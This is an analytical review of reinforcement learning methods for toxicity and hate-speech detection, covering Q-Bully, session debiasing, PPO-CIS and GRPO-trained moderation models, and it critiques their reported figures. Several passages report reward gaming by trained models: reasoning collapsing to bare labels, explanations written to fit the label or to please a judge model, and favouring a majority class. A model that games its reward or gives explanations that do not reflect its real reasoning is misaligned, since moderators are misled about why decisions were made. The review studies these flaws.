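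Q-Bully, a cyberbullying detector that Aind, Ramnaney and Sethia introduced in 2020, divides a post into more steps. According to *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks using Machine Learning Models* (Nivethitha and Jayashree, 2021), each word is a state, and the two actions are "offensive" and "non-offensive". The detector goes through the sentence word by word, receives a positive reward for a right choice and a negative one for a wrong choice, and stores what it learns in a table. The table has one value, Q, for each pair of word and action. The standard Q-learning update is

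Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here, s is the current word, a is the chosen action, r is the reward, and s′ is the next word. The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and γ sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose an abusive comment ends with "loser", the table starts at zero, and α is 0.1. Choosing "offensive" earns a reward of 1, so the value for "loser" and "offensive" rises to 0.1, and the next such comment raises it to 0.19. If 90% of the comments that end with "loser" are abusive, this value settles around 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and the value for "non-offensive" settles around −0.8. A researcher could get the same information by counting how many of the comments that end with "loser" are abusive.

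For words earlier in the sentence, the formula also adds the value of the next word. The next word is the same whichever label the detector chooses, so Q-learning's look-ahead adds the same amount to both actions and doesn't affect which one scores higher. Because each state is a single word, the table also has only one entry for "loser", with the same values in "you're a loser" and "I felt like a loser".

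Nivethitha and Jayashree report that Q-Bully correctly classified 93% of 10,000 comments and 89.5% of the whole dataset. They consider it a weakness that accuracy did not improve with more data. This is probably because Q-Bully uses a table of values for single words, and extra comments can refine those values but cannot add information about context. They suggest replacing the table with a neural network, an approach known as deep Q-learning.

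These figures are hard to judge because Nivethitha and Jayashree do not give the share of bullying comments in Q-Bully's data. When bullying is rare, a detector that labels every comment harmless can score just as high. They also leave out the sizes of Q-Bully's training and test sets, though they warn in the same review that an accuracy figure is hard to believe without them.

Singh (2020) tried reinforcement learning on online conversations in a University of Maryland, Baltimore County thesis, *Detecting Toxicity in a Diverse Online Conversation Using Reinforcement Learning*. Singh reports computational advantages, and accuracy and F1 scores competitive with the baselines. (F1 is high only when a detector finds most of the toxic texts and raises few false alarms.) *PPO-CIS* (Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt, 2026) identifies the method as deep Q-learning and also describes its performance as comparable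 to that of traditional models. Similar performance is expected if the reward is nearly equivalent to the usual training objective.

### One label, one reward

If a correct label earns +1 and a wrong one −1, then

expected reward = accuracy · 1 + (1 − accuracy) · (−1) = 2 · accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 93% gives an expected reward of 0.86, and 89.5% gives 0.79. This reward always rises with accuracy, so the detector with the highest expected reward also has the highest accuracy.

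The two kinds of training still differ in how much each example changes the classifier. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If p is the probability that a two-label classifier gives to the correct label, cross-entropy pushes the raw score towards that label with a strength of 1 − p, while training on the expected reward pushes it with a strength of 2p(1 − p).

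| Probability of the correct label | Push from cross-entropy | Push from the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

When a classifier is confidently wrong, reinforcement learning corrects it about 25 times more weakly than supervised training does, because a policy learns from the labels it tries and rarely tries one with a very low predicted probability. This usually makes reinforcement learning slower. It can help if many of the training labels are wrong, since a confident classifier is then less likely to learn them, but researchers can get the same effect by changing the loss function.

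A better reason to use a reward, though not a decisive one, is that some errors are worse than others. Suppose a correct label earns +1, a false alarm −1 and a missed toxic post −5, and let p be the probability that a post is toxic. Flagging the post has an expected reward of 2p − 1, and passing it has 1 − 6p, so flagging is better whenever p is above 0.25. A developer could make the same decisions without reinforcement learning by lowering an ordinary classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, provided the classifier's probabilities are reliable.

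A threshold is not enough when the outcome depends on several decisions together, as when choosing which accounts in a social network to warn about bullying. The benefit of warning one account depends on which of its neighbours have already been warned, so each choice affects the next. A double deep Q-network can learn to make these choices, using one neural network to choose an action and another to estimate the action's value, which keeps the estimates from running too high. But choosing accounts well from a map of connections is not evidence that the system can recognise bullying in text.

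Reinforcement learning can also guide how a detector adapts to new conditions. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Reinforcement Learning–Guided Adaptive Tuning for Out-of-Distribution Harmful Text Detection* and report better results than existing methods when the platform or time period changes.

### From single posts to comment sessions

Yi and Zubiaga point out that a single post cannot show repetition or an imbalance of power. Researchers have therefore moved towards analysing sessions, which consist of a post and the comments under it.

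Scoring each comment separately and combining the results can misclassify whole sessions. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless comments, and a program flags a session if any comment in it is flagged. If the errors are independent, the program will flag 78% of harmless 50-comment sessions. A majority vote avoids this, but it misses a session in which three people bully someone among 20 friendly comments.

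*Bias Mitigation for Toxicity Detection via Sequential Decisions* (Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study of bias in session detection, tests the majority vote. Perspective labelled every comment in 2,218 Instagram sessions, and each session got the label that most of its comments had. This was right for 48% of sessions, while labelling every session harmless would have been right for 71%. A hierarchical attention network, which combines words into comments and comments into a session, was right for 78%.

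The comparison may be unfair to Perspective. Cheng and colleagues report passing its probabilities through a logistic function before turning them into labels, which would put every score between 0.50 and 0.73. A majority vote is also a poor way to find bullying by a minority.

*SCCD* (2025), a collection of Chinese sessions, provides further evidence that comments improve detection. Unlike earlier collections, it has detailed labels for individual comments as well as sessions. However, a language model produced most of the comment labels. The vocabulary may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers gathered the data by searching for keywords on chosen topics.

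Even a whole session is incomplete evidence. It can show ten people attacking someone under one photograph, but a detector would need to link messages across posts to find one person leaving a single insult under every photograph for a month. Some imbalances of power, such as one pupil's popularity at school, may never appear in the text.

### Reducing bias over a session

Detectors trained on sessions, like those trained on posts, can rely too heavily on particular words. In *Mitigating Bias in Session-based Cyberbullying Detection*, Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2021) found that sessions containing words such as "gay" or "black" were more likely to be classified as bullying. They used reinforcement learning to reduce this bias, with a preset list of sensitive words and no extra annotation, and reported that detection also improved.

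The 2022 study extended the method to several biases at once. By the paper's counts, about 44% of the Instagram sessions with swear words are toxic, compared with 21% of the others. Swearing is therefore a useful clue, and a classifier might rely on it, but most sessions that contain it are not toxic.

Each training episode uses one randomly chosen session. The state is the comments so far, and the action is to label the session toxic or harmless. After each new comment the classifier receives

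reward = −prediction loss − Σ αᵢ · ( gaps in false-alarm rates + gaps in miss rates )

The sum runs over the types of bias, and αᵢ is the weight of each. If the classifier flags 20% of harmless sessions with swear words and 5% of those without, the gap in false-alarm rates is 0.15. For dialect, the 2022 method compares every pair of groups, while the 2021 method compares each group with the overall rate.

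This reward can account for the gap in false-alarm rates between two groups, which a reward for single labels cannot, because the gap depends on decisions about many sessions. The false-alarm rate is calculated by counting yes-or-no decisions, and a tiny change to the model usually changes none of them. Ordinary training therefore needs a smooth substitute for the rate, whereas reinforcement learning can use the rate itself.

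The approach is less sequential than it looks, though, because the classifier's label doesn't affect what people write next. The Instagram data also have only one label per session, so even if the bullying starts at the tenth comment, the classifier gets a higher reward for calling the session toxic after two friendly comments. Comment-level labels like those in *SCCD* would allow the reward to change when the bullying starts.

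For comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained the same attention network with fairness constraints, which add a penalty for bias to ordinary training. In the table, bias is the sum of the gaps, so lower is better.

| Method on Instagram | Reinforcement learning | Swear-word bias | Dialect bias | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged network | No | 0.078 | 0.867 | 0.595 |
| Constraint on dialect, compared with overall rate | No | 0.106 | 0.290 | 0.842 |
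| Constraint on dialect, pairwise | No | 0.078 | 0.232 | 0.825 |
| 2021 method, aimed at swear words | Yes | 0.189 | 0.347 | 0.809 |
| 2021 method, aimed at dialect | Yes | 0.203 | 0.268 | 0.839 |
| 2022 method, aimed at both | Yes | 0.068 | 0.238 | 0.850 |

The 2022 method has the lowest total bias, at 0.305, but the pairwise constraint reaches 0.310 without reinforcement learning. Their F1 scores differ somewhat more, at 0.850 and 0.825 respectively. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from penalising bias at all and from comparing groups in pairs. On Jigsaw's comments, where the researchers measured bias by gender and race, the 2022 method's total bias is again slightly lower than the best constraint's, at 0.460 compared with 0.482.

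The 2021 method performed worse than its original abstract suggests. When it targeted swear words, the swear-word bias was more than twice that of the unchanged network. The 2022 paper describes a reduction when discussing its charts, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. This comparison is also the only rerun of the 2021 method here, and it is not independent because the same researchers carried it out.

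There are two other reasons to be cautious about these results. Every debiased model in the table has a much higher F1 than the unchanged network, although penalising bias usually lowers accuracy slightly, so the unchanged network may have had too little training. Also, a program inferred the dialect groups from word use, and one group has only about 28 sessions, none of them toxic, so it has no miss rate to compare with the others.

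Later work has gone back to methods without reinforcement learning. *ID-XCB* combines bias constraints with adversarial training, which trains a model to ignore misleading cues. It reports less swear-word bias and better detection than earlier debiasing methods on two session datasets.

### PPO-CIS: choosing the next classifier

A platform that receives thousands of posts a second may not be able to run its best classifier on all of them. A cascade runs a fast classifier first and uses slower ones only for posts whose labels are still uncertain. Most cascades follow fixed rules, but Bodaghi and colleagues trained a policy with PPO to decide, for each post, which classifier to run next and when to stop.

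Their system has eight classifiers. Four are convolutional networks, which look for short patterns of words and run quickly. The other four are transformers, including BERT, which take more of the context into account but are much slower. An episode is the handling of one post:

1. The state is a list of eight numbers, one for each classifier. A number is −1 if that classifier has not run, and otherwise its confidence.
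2. In the first stage, the policy can run a fast classifier or choose a label. If it chooses "harmless", the episode ends.
3. A post that looks toxic goes to the second stage, where the policy can run more accurate classifiers before it chooses the final label. Posts that it labels toxic there go to human moderators.

In one of the paper's examples, the first classifier returns a score of 0.58, which is too uncertain to classify the post. The policy then runs another fast classifier, gets a score of 0.91, and labels the post harmless without using a transformer. This is a real sequence of decisions because each action determines the information available for the next one.

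With the settings that Bodaghi and colleagues used, the reward for a post that takes t seconds, up to a limit of one second, is

reward = ( 10 if correct, −20 if wrong ) + 1 + 10 · log₂( 1 − t )

The fastest classifier takes 0.0037 seconds, for a time reward of 0.95. Running BERT afterwards adds 0.2176 seconds and lowers the time reward to −2.61, a loss of about 3.6. The reward for a correct label is 30 higher than for a wrong one, so BERT is worth running only if it raises the chance of a correct label by at least 12 percentage points. This calculation leaves out a further term that rewards the number of posts per second over a whole batch.

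When a post takes longer than one second, the printed formula uses t − 1 instead of 1 − t, so the reward rises with the delay. A post that took five seconds would get a time reward of 21. This is probably a misprint, because the paper describes a penalty that grows with the delay. It should have made little difference, since running all eight classifiers in sequence takes only about 0.78 seconds on average.

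Bodaghi and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 posts from their own dataset, AugmenToxic, and 2,000 from ToxiGen. They also tested CETRA, a reinforcement learning system that other researchers had designed to choose malware detectors, and a version of their cascade that used an older algorithm, ACER, instead of PPO.

| System | AugmenToxic accuracy | Time per post | ToxiGen accuracy | Time per post |
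| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest single classifier | 90.3% | 0.0037 s | 90.1% | 0.0190 s |
| BERT alone | 93.2% | 0.2176 s | 93.9% | 0.2442 s |
| Most accurate fixed cascade | 96.2% | 0.0234 s | 97.1% | 0.0324 s |
| CETRA, most accurate version | 95.7% | 0.0206 s | 94.4% | 0.0230 s |
| Same cascade with ACER | 97.8% | 0.0094 s | 96.9% | 0.0097 s |
| PPO-CIS | 98.2% | 0.0052 s | 97.0% | 0.0068 s |

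PPO-CIS makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the best fixed cascade on AugmenToxic. (The paper's headline gain of 2.10% is relative, and the absolute difference is 2.02 percentage points.) The fixed cascade is very slightly more accurate on ToxiGen. PPO-CIS is consistently faster, but the ACER version has much of the same speed advantage, so the designs of the cascade and the reward probably matter more than the choice of PPO.

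A cascade can be more accurate than any of its classifiers because they make different mistakes. On a larger test set, BERT correctly classified 92% of the comments that the fastest classifier got wrong. But the policy also learned from labelled examples which combinations of scores to trust. An ordinary classifier trained on the same eight scores could learn this too, but the comparison does not include one, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from reinforcement learning.

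The reported times are inconsistent. Bodaghi and colleagues report that BERT alone takes 0.2176 seconds per post, but that a fixed cascade that runs BERT first on every post takes 0.0116 seconds, which they call one of their most surprising results. The cascade cannot be faster than BERT alone if both figures measure the same thing, though processing posts in batches might explain the difference. PPO-CIS has a similar problem. If every post goes through at least the fastest classifier, an average of 0.0052 seconds leaves time to run even the quickest transformer on only about 1% of posts. That seems too few to account for the 8-point accuracy gap between PPO-CIS and the fastest classifier, since the other convolutional networks mostly make the same mistakes as the fastest one.

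The claim that PPO-CIS is about 42 times as fast as BERT is therefore unreliable. Its advantage over the fixed cascade is more credible, but probably smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives speeds of 384 posts per second for PPO-CIS and 42.74 for the fixed cascade, a ninefold gain, but the times per post imply 192 and 43, a gain of about four and a half times.

In the AugmenToxic data, people wrote all the harmless posts, while a language model wrote 88% of the toxic ones. A classifier that only recognised machine-written text could therefore reach 94% accuracy, higher than BERT's. The classifiers must have learned more than this, because they also did well on ToxiGen, where a machine wrote everything. But recognising machine-written text may have inflated their AugmenToxic scores, and neither test shows how the system handles abuse written by people.

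Half the posts in both tests are toxic, far more than on most platforms. At PPO-CIS's error rates on AugmenToxic, about 2% of the posts it flags in the test are harmless. If only 8% of posts were toxic, as in Civil Comments, about 19% of the flagged posts that moderators review would be harmless. The system might also run faster with fewer toxic posts, since more posts would leave after the first stage. Bodaghi and colleagues have not yet tested it on live traffic, where the volume of posts varies, but are building a simulation to test it under those conditions.

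## Does rewarding correct labels make reasoning models better at detecting hate speech?

Rewarding correct labels can improve detection, but it rarely works well alone. It can replace much of the labelled data a model would otherwise need, but it also tends to shorten the model's reasoning to almost nothing, and on hateful memes it has done worse than supervised fine-tuning. The best results come from teaching the model the content policy first and then rewarding more than the final label. The largest study covers moderation tasks that Meta does not identify as hate speech, so the direct evidence comes from smaller experiments, mostly on memes.

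### How the training works

The prompt contains an instruction, a content policy and a post. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a label in a fixed format. The reward is 1 if the label matches an expert's and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy bans comparing ethnic groups to animals, and the post reads, "Another boat came in last night. Someone call pest control." The post contains no slur. To apply the rule, the model has to work out that the boat carried migrants and that pest control deals with vermin. Different attempts may reason differently, so the overall probability of a label is an average over everything the model might write first:

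P( violation | post, policy ) = Σ P( reasoning ) · P( violation | reasoning )

Rewarding correct labels differs more from supervised fine-tuning when the model writes out its reasoning. Fine-tuning needs examples of good reasoning to imitate, but experts usually record only their decision. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that led to the right label.

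Most of this work uses GRPO. If two of eight attempts at the pest control post give the correct label, GRPO makes every token in those two more likely, including any bad argument that happened to lead to the correct label.

### Meta's study

A team at Meta applied this method to three tasks from the company's products (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*). Each task is a yes-or-no decision about a policy violation, and the team calls them only Task1, Task2 and Task3. A sample prompt includes an account's name, biography and follower count, and one grading question is whether the model compared two profile images correctly, so at least one task seems to be about accounts more than hateful posts.

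Meta has good reason to want to use fewer labels. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and raises the cost at least tenfold.

The main measure is recall at 90% precision. Engineers set the threshold for flagging so that 90% of flagged items are violations, then measure the share of all violations the model catches. If 500 posts break the rules and recall is 0.60, the model catches 300 of them and wrongly flags about 33 harmless posts. This measure suits a platform that must limit wrongful removals.

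Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images. Reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples (661 for Task1 and 200 for Task3) often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. After supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning usually added another 5 to 15 percentage points of recall, but it added little after fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The team suspects that heavy supervised training fixes the model's response patterns so firmly that it no longer explores other lines of reasoning.

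Much of the improvement came from consistency. On Task2, the fine-tuned model was right 72% of the time on a single attempt, and at least half of its 32 attempts were right for 77% of items. After reinforcement learning, a single attempt was right 82% of the time, so training helped more than voting over 32 attempts did. The researchers also treat the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts as a loose ceiling on what training could achieve. This ceiling means very little with only two possible labels, because random guessing would almost always be right at least once.

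Reinforcement learning needs fewer labels but more computation. With 64 attempts per example, one pass through 661 examples requires about 42,000 written answers. On Task1, recall at 90% precision was 0.17 with 8 attempts per example, 0.65 with 64 and 0.55 with 128. Larger batches raised recall from 0.18 to 0.85, so a team with too little computing power could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

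### Training on 61 examples

GRPO learns nothing about labels from a post when the model gives it the same label in every attempt. With eight attempts per group, a model that labels a post correctly 95% of the time will be right in every attempt in 66% of groups. If it is right half the time, all eight attempts will agree in fewer than 1% of groups.

Liu and colleagues used this to choose training data. They had Qwen3 8B label each Task1 example six times, then sorted the examples into three groups: easy (all six labels were right), hard (all six were wrong), and disagreements (some were right and some were wrong).

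| Training examples for Task1 | Number | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreements and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreements only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The 61 disagreements were as useful as the whole set. Finding them requires no labels, just a check for whether the model contradicts itself, so a platform could run a model on unlabelled posts and send only the disagreements to its experts.

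The team describes this as up to 100 times the data efficiency of supervised fine-tuning, but that figure comes from one task. The easy, hard and disagreement groups also add up to 703 examples instead of 677, though the total would be right with 540 easy examples. Removing the hard examples did not improve F1, contrary to the team's description. In another of the study's experiments, Qwen3 8B reaches no more than 0.61 on Task1, and the team does not explain the gap.

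*BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating video advertisements, instead selects examples that the model gets wrong on all four attempts. If GRPO rewarded only correct labels, the model could learn almost nothing from these examples until it started getting some of them right. *BLM-Guard* also rewards the reasoning, so two wrong answers can still get different scores.

### Reasoning that shrinks or fits the label

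When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct labels, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it was little more than "true" or "false". A correct label earns the same reward however short the reasoning is, so the reward does nothing to prevent this shortening.

The team had removed the KL penalty because their results were better without it. But keeping it might not have prevented the collapse. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty while training a model on memes, and the model's answers also became shorter as the reward rose.

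Shorter reasoning can look more truthful. If 5% of a model's factual statements are wrong, an explanation with 20 statements contains one error on average, and an explanation with two contains 0.1. Meta's team measured fewer factual errors as training went on and attributed most of the drop to this effect.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning kept the model's reasoning orderly, but it also led the model to write plausible explanations that supported its label without being grounded in the policy. Without the fine-tuning, the model ignored its instructions more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both kinds of error, so the measurements depend on another model's interpretation of the policy.

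A moderator who reads such an explanation may wrongly assume it gives the real reason for the decision. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) tested four open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models gave plausible explanations in response to simple questions about toxicity, but their responses became inconsistent or irrelevant when the researchers asked how each reason supported the verdict.

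One remedy is to make the label depend entirely on the written text. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model summarises a post and a second model labels it from the summary alone. The first model is rewarded when the second gets the label right, so it will usually lose the reward if its summary leaves out the offending detail. It could still learn to write summaries that hint at the answer.

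### A reward with four parts

Liu and colleagues instead added to the reward. Their full version gives equal weight to four scores:

reward = ¼ · ( correct label + correct format + suitable length + quality of reasoning )

Another language model or human annotations supply the last score, using a list of questions about whether the reasoning follows the instructions and applies the policy properly. The values below are invented:

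| Output | Label | Format | Length | Reasoning | Reward for label and format only | Four-part reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right label after five words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Right label after sound reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong label after careful reasoning with one mistake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The four-part reward encourages a model to write sound reasoning. It can also score a wrong answer with good reasoning above a right answer with none, so when developers set the weights, they decide how much accuracy to risk for better explanations.

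In practice, the extra scores seem to have improved accuracy. These are the results for Task1, with 95% intervals presumably in brackets:

| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | Label and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | With length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3 8B | With length and reasoning | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
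| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Label and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With length and reasoning | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Both models improved by 12 or 13 points, but the intervals overlap, so neither model's result is conclusive on its own. Length alone did not improve Qwen3's F1, which suggests that longer reasoning helps little unless something also checks its content.

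The judge can introduce its own errors. *HARM* describes a test of general-purpose reward models on explanations of offensive posts, using a collection of 370,788 explanations with different amounts of human-annotated context. The reward models systematically gave lower scores to explanations with more context, which were often more offensive. A good explanation of the pest control post has to say that it compares migrants to vermin, so a judge that gives low scores to such sentences would train the detector to write vague explanations.

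OpenAI did not directly train the chains of thought of its open moderation models, because it wants to use them to learn how the models reach decisions, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). As a result, the reasoning can contain invented content or misstate the policy. Meta's approach should produce better-looking explanations, but part of the improvement may come from learning to write what the judge scores highly.

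### All-or-nothing confidence

Platforms usually want the probability that a post violates their rules, so that they can remove the clearest violations and send doubtful posts to human reviewers. Reasoning models are bad at providing this probability because they have normally stated a conclusion in their reasoning before they write the label. The label therefore gets a probability close to 0 or 1, even when another attempt would have produced the opposite label.

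Liu and colleagues dealt with this by sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the resulting probabilities. If five attempts give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.02, the average is 0.79, which reflects the disagreement. On Task2 this raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05, with no clear benefit beyond four attempts. However, checking each post with four attempts takes four times as much computation.

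Their second method needs only one attempt. After reasoning, the model writes a first decision, answers a few narrower questions, such as whether the post contains a link, and then writes a final decision. On Task3, scoring with this extra reflection raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, rose less, from 0.77 to 0.89. The model apparently already ranked posts fairly well, but its scores were so extreme that there was almost no usable threshold at 90% precision.

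### Reading a new policy

Putting the policy in the prompt should let a platform change its rules without retraining the model. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner works this way. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company rewarded a model for matching the correct judgments of human experts on policy-labelling tasks. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models based on the same approach, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

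OpenAI's hardest test gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every one right. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would score 48%, so these figures are much lower than the accuracy on each policy. The second test uses ToxicChat.

| Model | Right on all policies | ToxicChat F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 75.9 |
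| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 81.3 |

Training for moderation raised the multi-policy score by 11 to 14 points, whereas the larger model scored less than 3 points higher than the smaller one after the same training. On ToxicChat, training raised the score by only 3 to 4 points. Reasoning is not essential for a good score on ToxicChat, since Qwen3Guard reached 82.8 in its loose mode after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, though on far more data.

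OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's results, because Meta trained its model on a few hundred examples of the task it would perform, while gpt-oss-safeguard has to apply a policy from the description alone. A platform with a stable policy and plenty of labels may do best with a dedicated classifier, while one whose rules change every month may prefer a reasoning model. Reasoning can require a lot of computation, though. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total.

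Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested more directly in *RSafe* whether a detector can follow a policy it was not trained on. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 10,000 public examples covering 18 categories of harm, rewarding it for the correct label and format. They then tested it on WildGuardTest, which comes from a different dataset with its own categories.

| Detector | F1, all prompts | F1, ordinary prompts | F1, adversarial prompts |
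| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard 8B | 0.772 | 0.872 | 0.609 |
| RSafe with its training categories | 0.772 | 0.845 | 0.668 |
| RSafe with the test's categories | 0.823 | 0.899 | 0.717 |

With its usual categories, RSafe only matched Meta's older LlamaGuard model overall. Naming the test's categories in the prompt raised RSafe's F1 by five points without more training. This is good evidence that RSafe uses the policy in its prompt, but not that it follows new rules better than LlamaGuard, because LlamaGuard kept its old categories. The test also covers many kinds of harmful request, so it doesn't measure how well RSafe would apply a new rule about hate speech.

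Zheng and colleagues also tested one version of their system without reasoning and another without reinforcement learning. The full system had the highest F1 of the three versions on five of six other tests. On the sixth, from OpenAI, the version without reasoning scored 0.780 and the full system 0.764. Reasoning therefore helped on most of these tests, but developers should check that it helps on their own task.

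Moderation systems can also adapt to changing rules without reinforcement learning. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores past decisions and labels a new post by a vote among the most similar cases. To change the policy, a moderator relabels the stored cases. The method requires no training and reached a precision of up to 86.8% and a recall of up to 90.1% on one of its test collections. It should work best where there are close precedents, whereas a model that reads the rules can at least attempt a new kind of case.

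### Hateful memes

Memes are a hard test for a detector because a harmless sentence can become hateful when placed over a particular photograph. Three studies compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on memes: *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), and the study by Kmainasi and colleagues. The table puts all F1 scores on a 100-point scale.

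| Study | Parameters | Best supervised version | Basic GRPO | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mei and colleagues | 3 billion | 71.9 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Mei and colleagues | 7 billion | 75.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | 7 billion | 83.7 | did not converge | 85.7 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | 8 billion | 78 | 75 | 80 |

Basic GRPO means something slightly different in each study. Mei and colleagues applied it after some supervised fine-tuning, Gu and colleagues left out the fine-tuning on reasoning, and Kmainasi and colleagues started from an untuned model. Gu and colleagues also used a different test, which covered a broader category of harmful memes. In all three studies, GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning only with the right preparation.

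Part of the problem is that a small model can do worse when it explains before labeling. Mei and colleagues' fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 71.9 when asked for a label directly, but 62.3 when asked to explain first. GRPO raised the lower score only slightly, to 63.4. The 7-billion-parameter model scored almost as well with explanations as without them.

The reward is also weak evidence that the reasoning was right. A detector that guesses between "hateful" and "harmless" will be right about half the time, and each correct guess earns the full reward even if the explanation is bad. If the detector must also choose among seven kinds of attack, such as mockery, dehumanisation or incitement, a random guess at the kind succeeds only one time in seven. A reward for the detailed label is therefore much better evidence that the model understood the meme.

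Mei and colleagues tested several ways of preparing the 7-billion-parameter model before applying the same reinforcement learning:

| Supervised fine-tuning on | F1 before reinforcement learning | F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Hateful or harmless labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Human-written explanations | 72.2 | 79.2 |
| Detailed labels | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| Detailed labels with a policy manual | 74.3 | 81.1 |

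Fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels gave almost the best initial score, but reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. The policy manual gave a similar initial score but a final score 7.6 points higher. Its definitions of targets and attacks probably gave the model better reasoning to try, which matters because GRPO can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces.

The order of training mattered too. The full method, ExPO-HM, spends the first half of reinforcement learning on detailed labels and then mixes in yes-or-no decisions. It also adds a bonus based on how certain the model is of its label once it has written the explanation:

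uncertainty = −Σ p · log p

A correct label given with 98% confidence earns the full bonus of 0.2, and a wrong one at that confidence lowers the reward by 0.05. At 50% confidence, a correct label earns no bonus and a wrong one earns 0.2, which reduces the penalty for a mistake made with low confidence. Adding this bonus raised F1 from 78.4 to 81.1.

Mei and colleagues treat low uncertainty as a sign of good reasoning. Across 60 runs of different methods, uncertainty had a strong negative correlation (−0.78) with another model's ratings of the explanations. But a better method could easily both lower uncertainty and raise ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that when one model writes two explanations, the more confident one is better. ExPO-HM was better calibrated than basic GRPO, but its wrong labels still had an average uncertainty of only 0.048, about what 99% confidence would give.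 Uncertainty would therefore give a platform little help in choosing which memes to send for human review.

People found ExPO-HM's explanations more helpful than basic GRPO's, rating them 2.2 out of 4 compared with 1.6. They judged that the explanation supported the label in all of ExPO-HM's answers and 96% of basic GRPO's, which suggests that an explanation can support its label and still be of little help.

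Gu and colleagues measured how much each training stage contributed. They collected 43,223 memes, relabelled them under one policy and added written reasoning. Fine-tuning a Qwen model directly gave an F1 of 81.6. Teaching it to describe memes and reason about them raised the score to 83.7, and GRPO raised it to 85.7. The improvement extended to a separate collection about LGBTQ+ topics, which the model had not trained on, where the full system scored 78.1 and the directly fine-tuned model 74.0.

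The relabelling shows how much a "correct" label depends on the policy. More than 36% of the labels from Facebook's Hateful Memes changed under the new definitions, which cover vulgar and violent content as well as discrimination. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an F1 of only 69.1 without training on these labels. Its precision was 87% and its recall 57%, so it may have applied a narrower definition of harm than the new one.

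Kmainasi and colleagues also tested four-way labelling of Arabic memes for propaganda rather than hate. GRPO without prior fine-tuning labelled 70.9% of memes correctly, but its macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, was only 0.332. About 66% of the test memes belonged to one category, so a model can earn a high reward by favouring it. Supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, with an extra reward for sufficiently long reasoning, raised macro-F1 to 0.597. An ordinary classifier that wrote no reasoning scored almost the same, 0.594, and labelled more memes correctly.

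The gain on hateful memes was small, from 0.78 to 0.80. It was statistically significant with the length reward but not without it. Each result comes from a single training run, and the significance test does not account for differences between runs.

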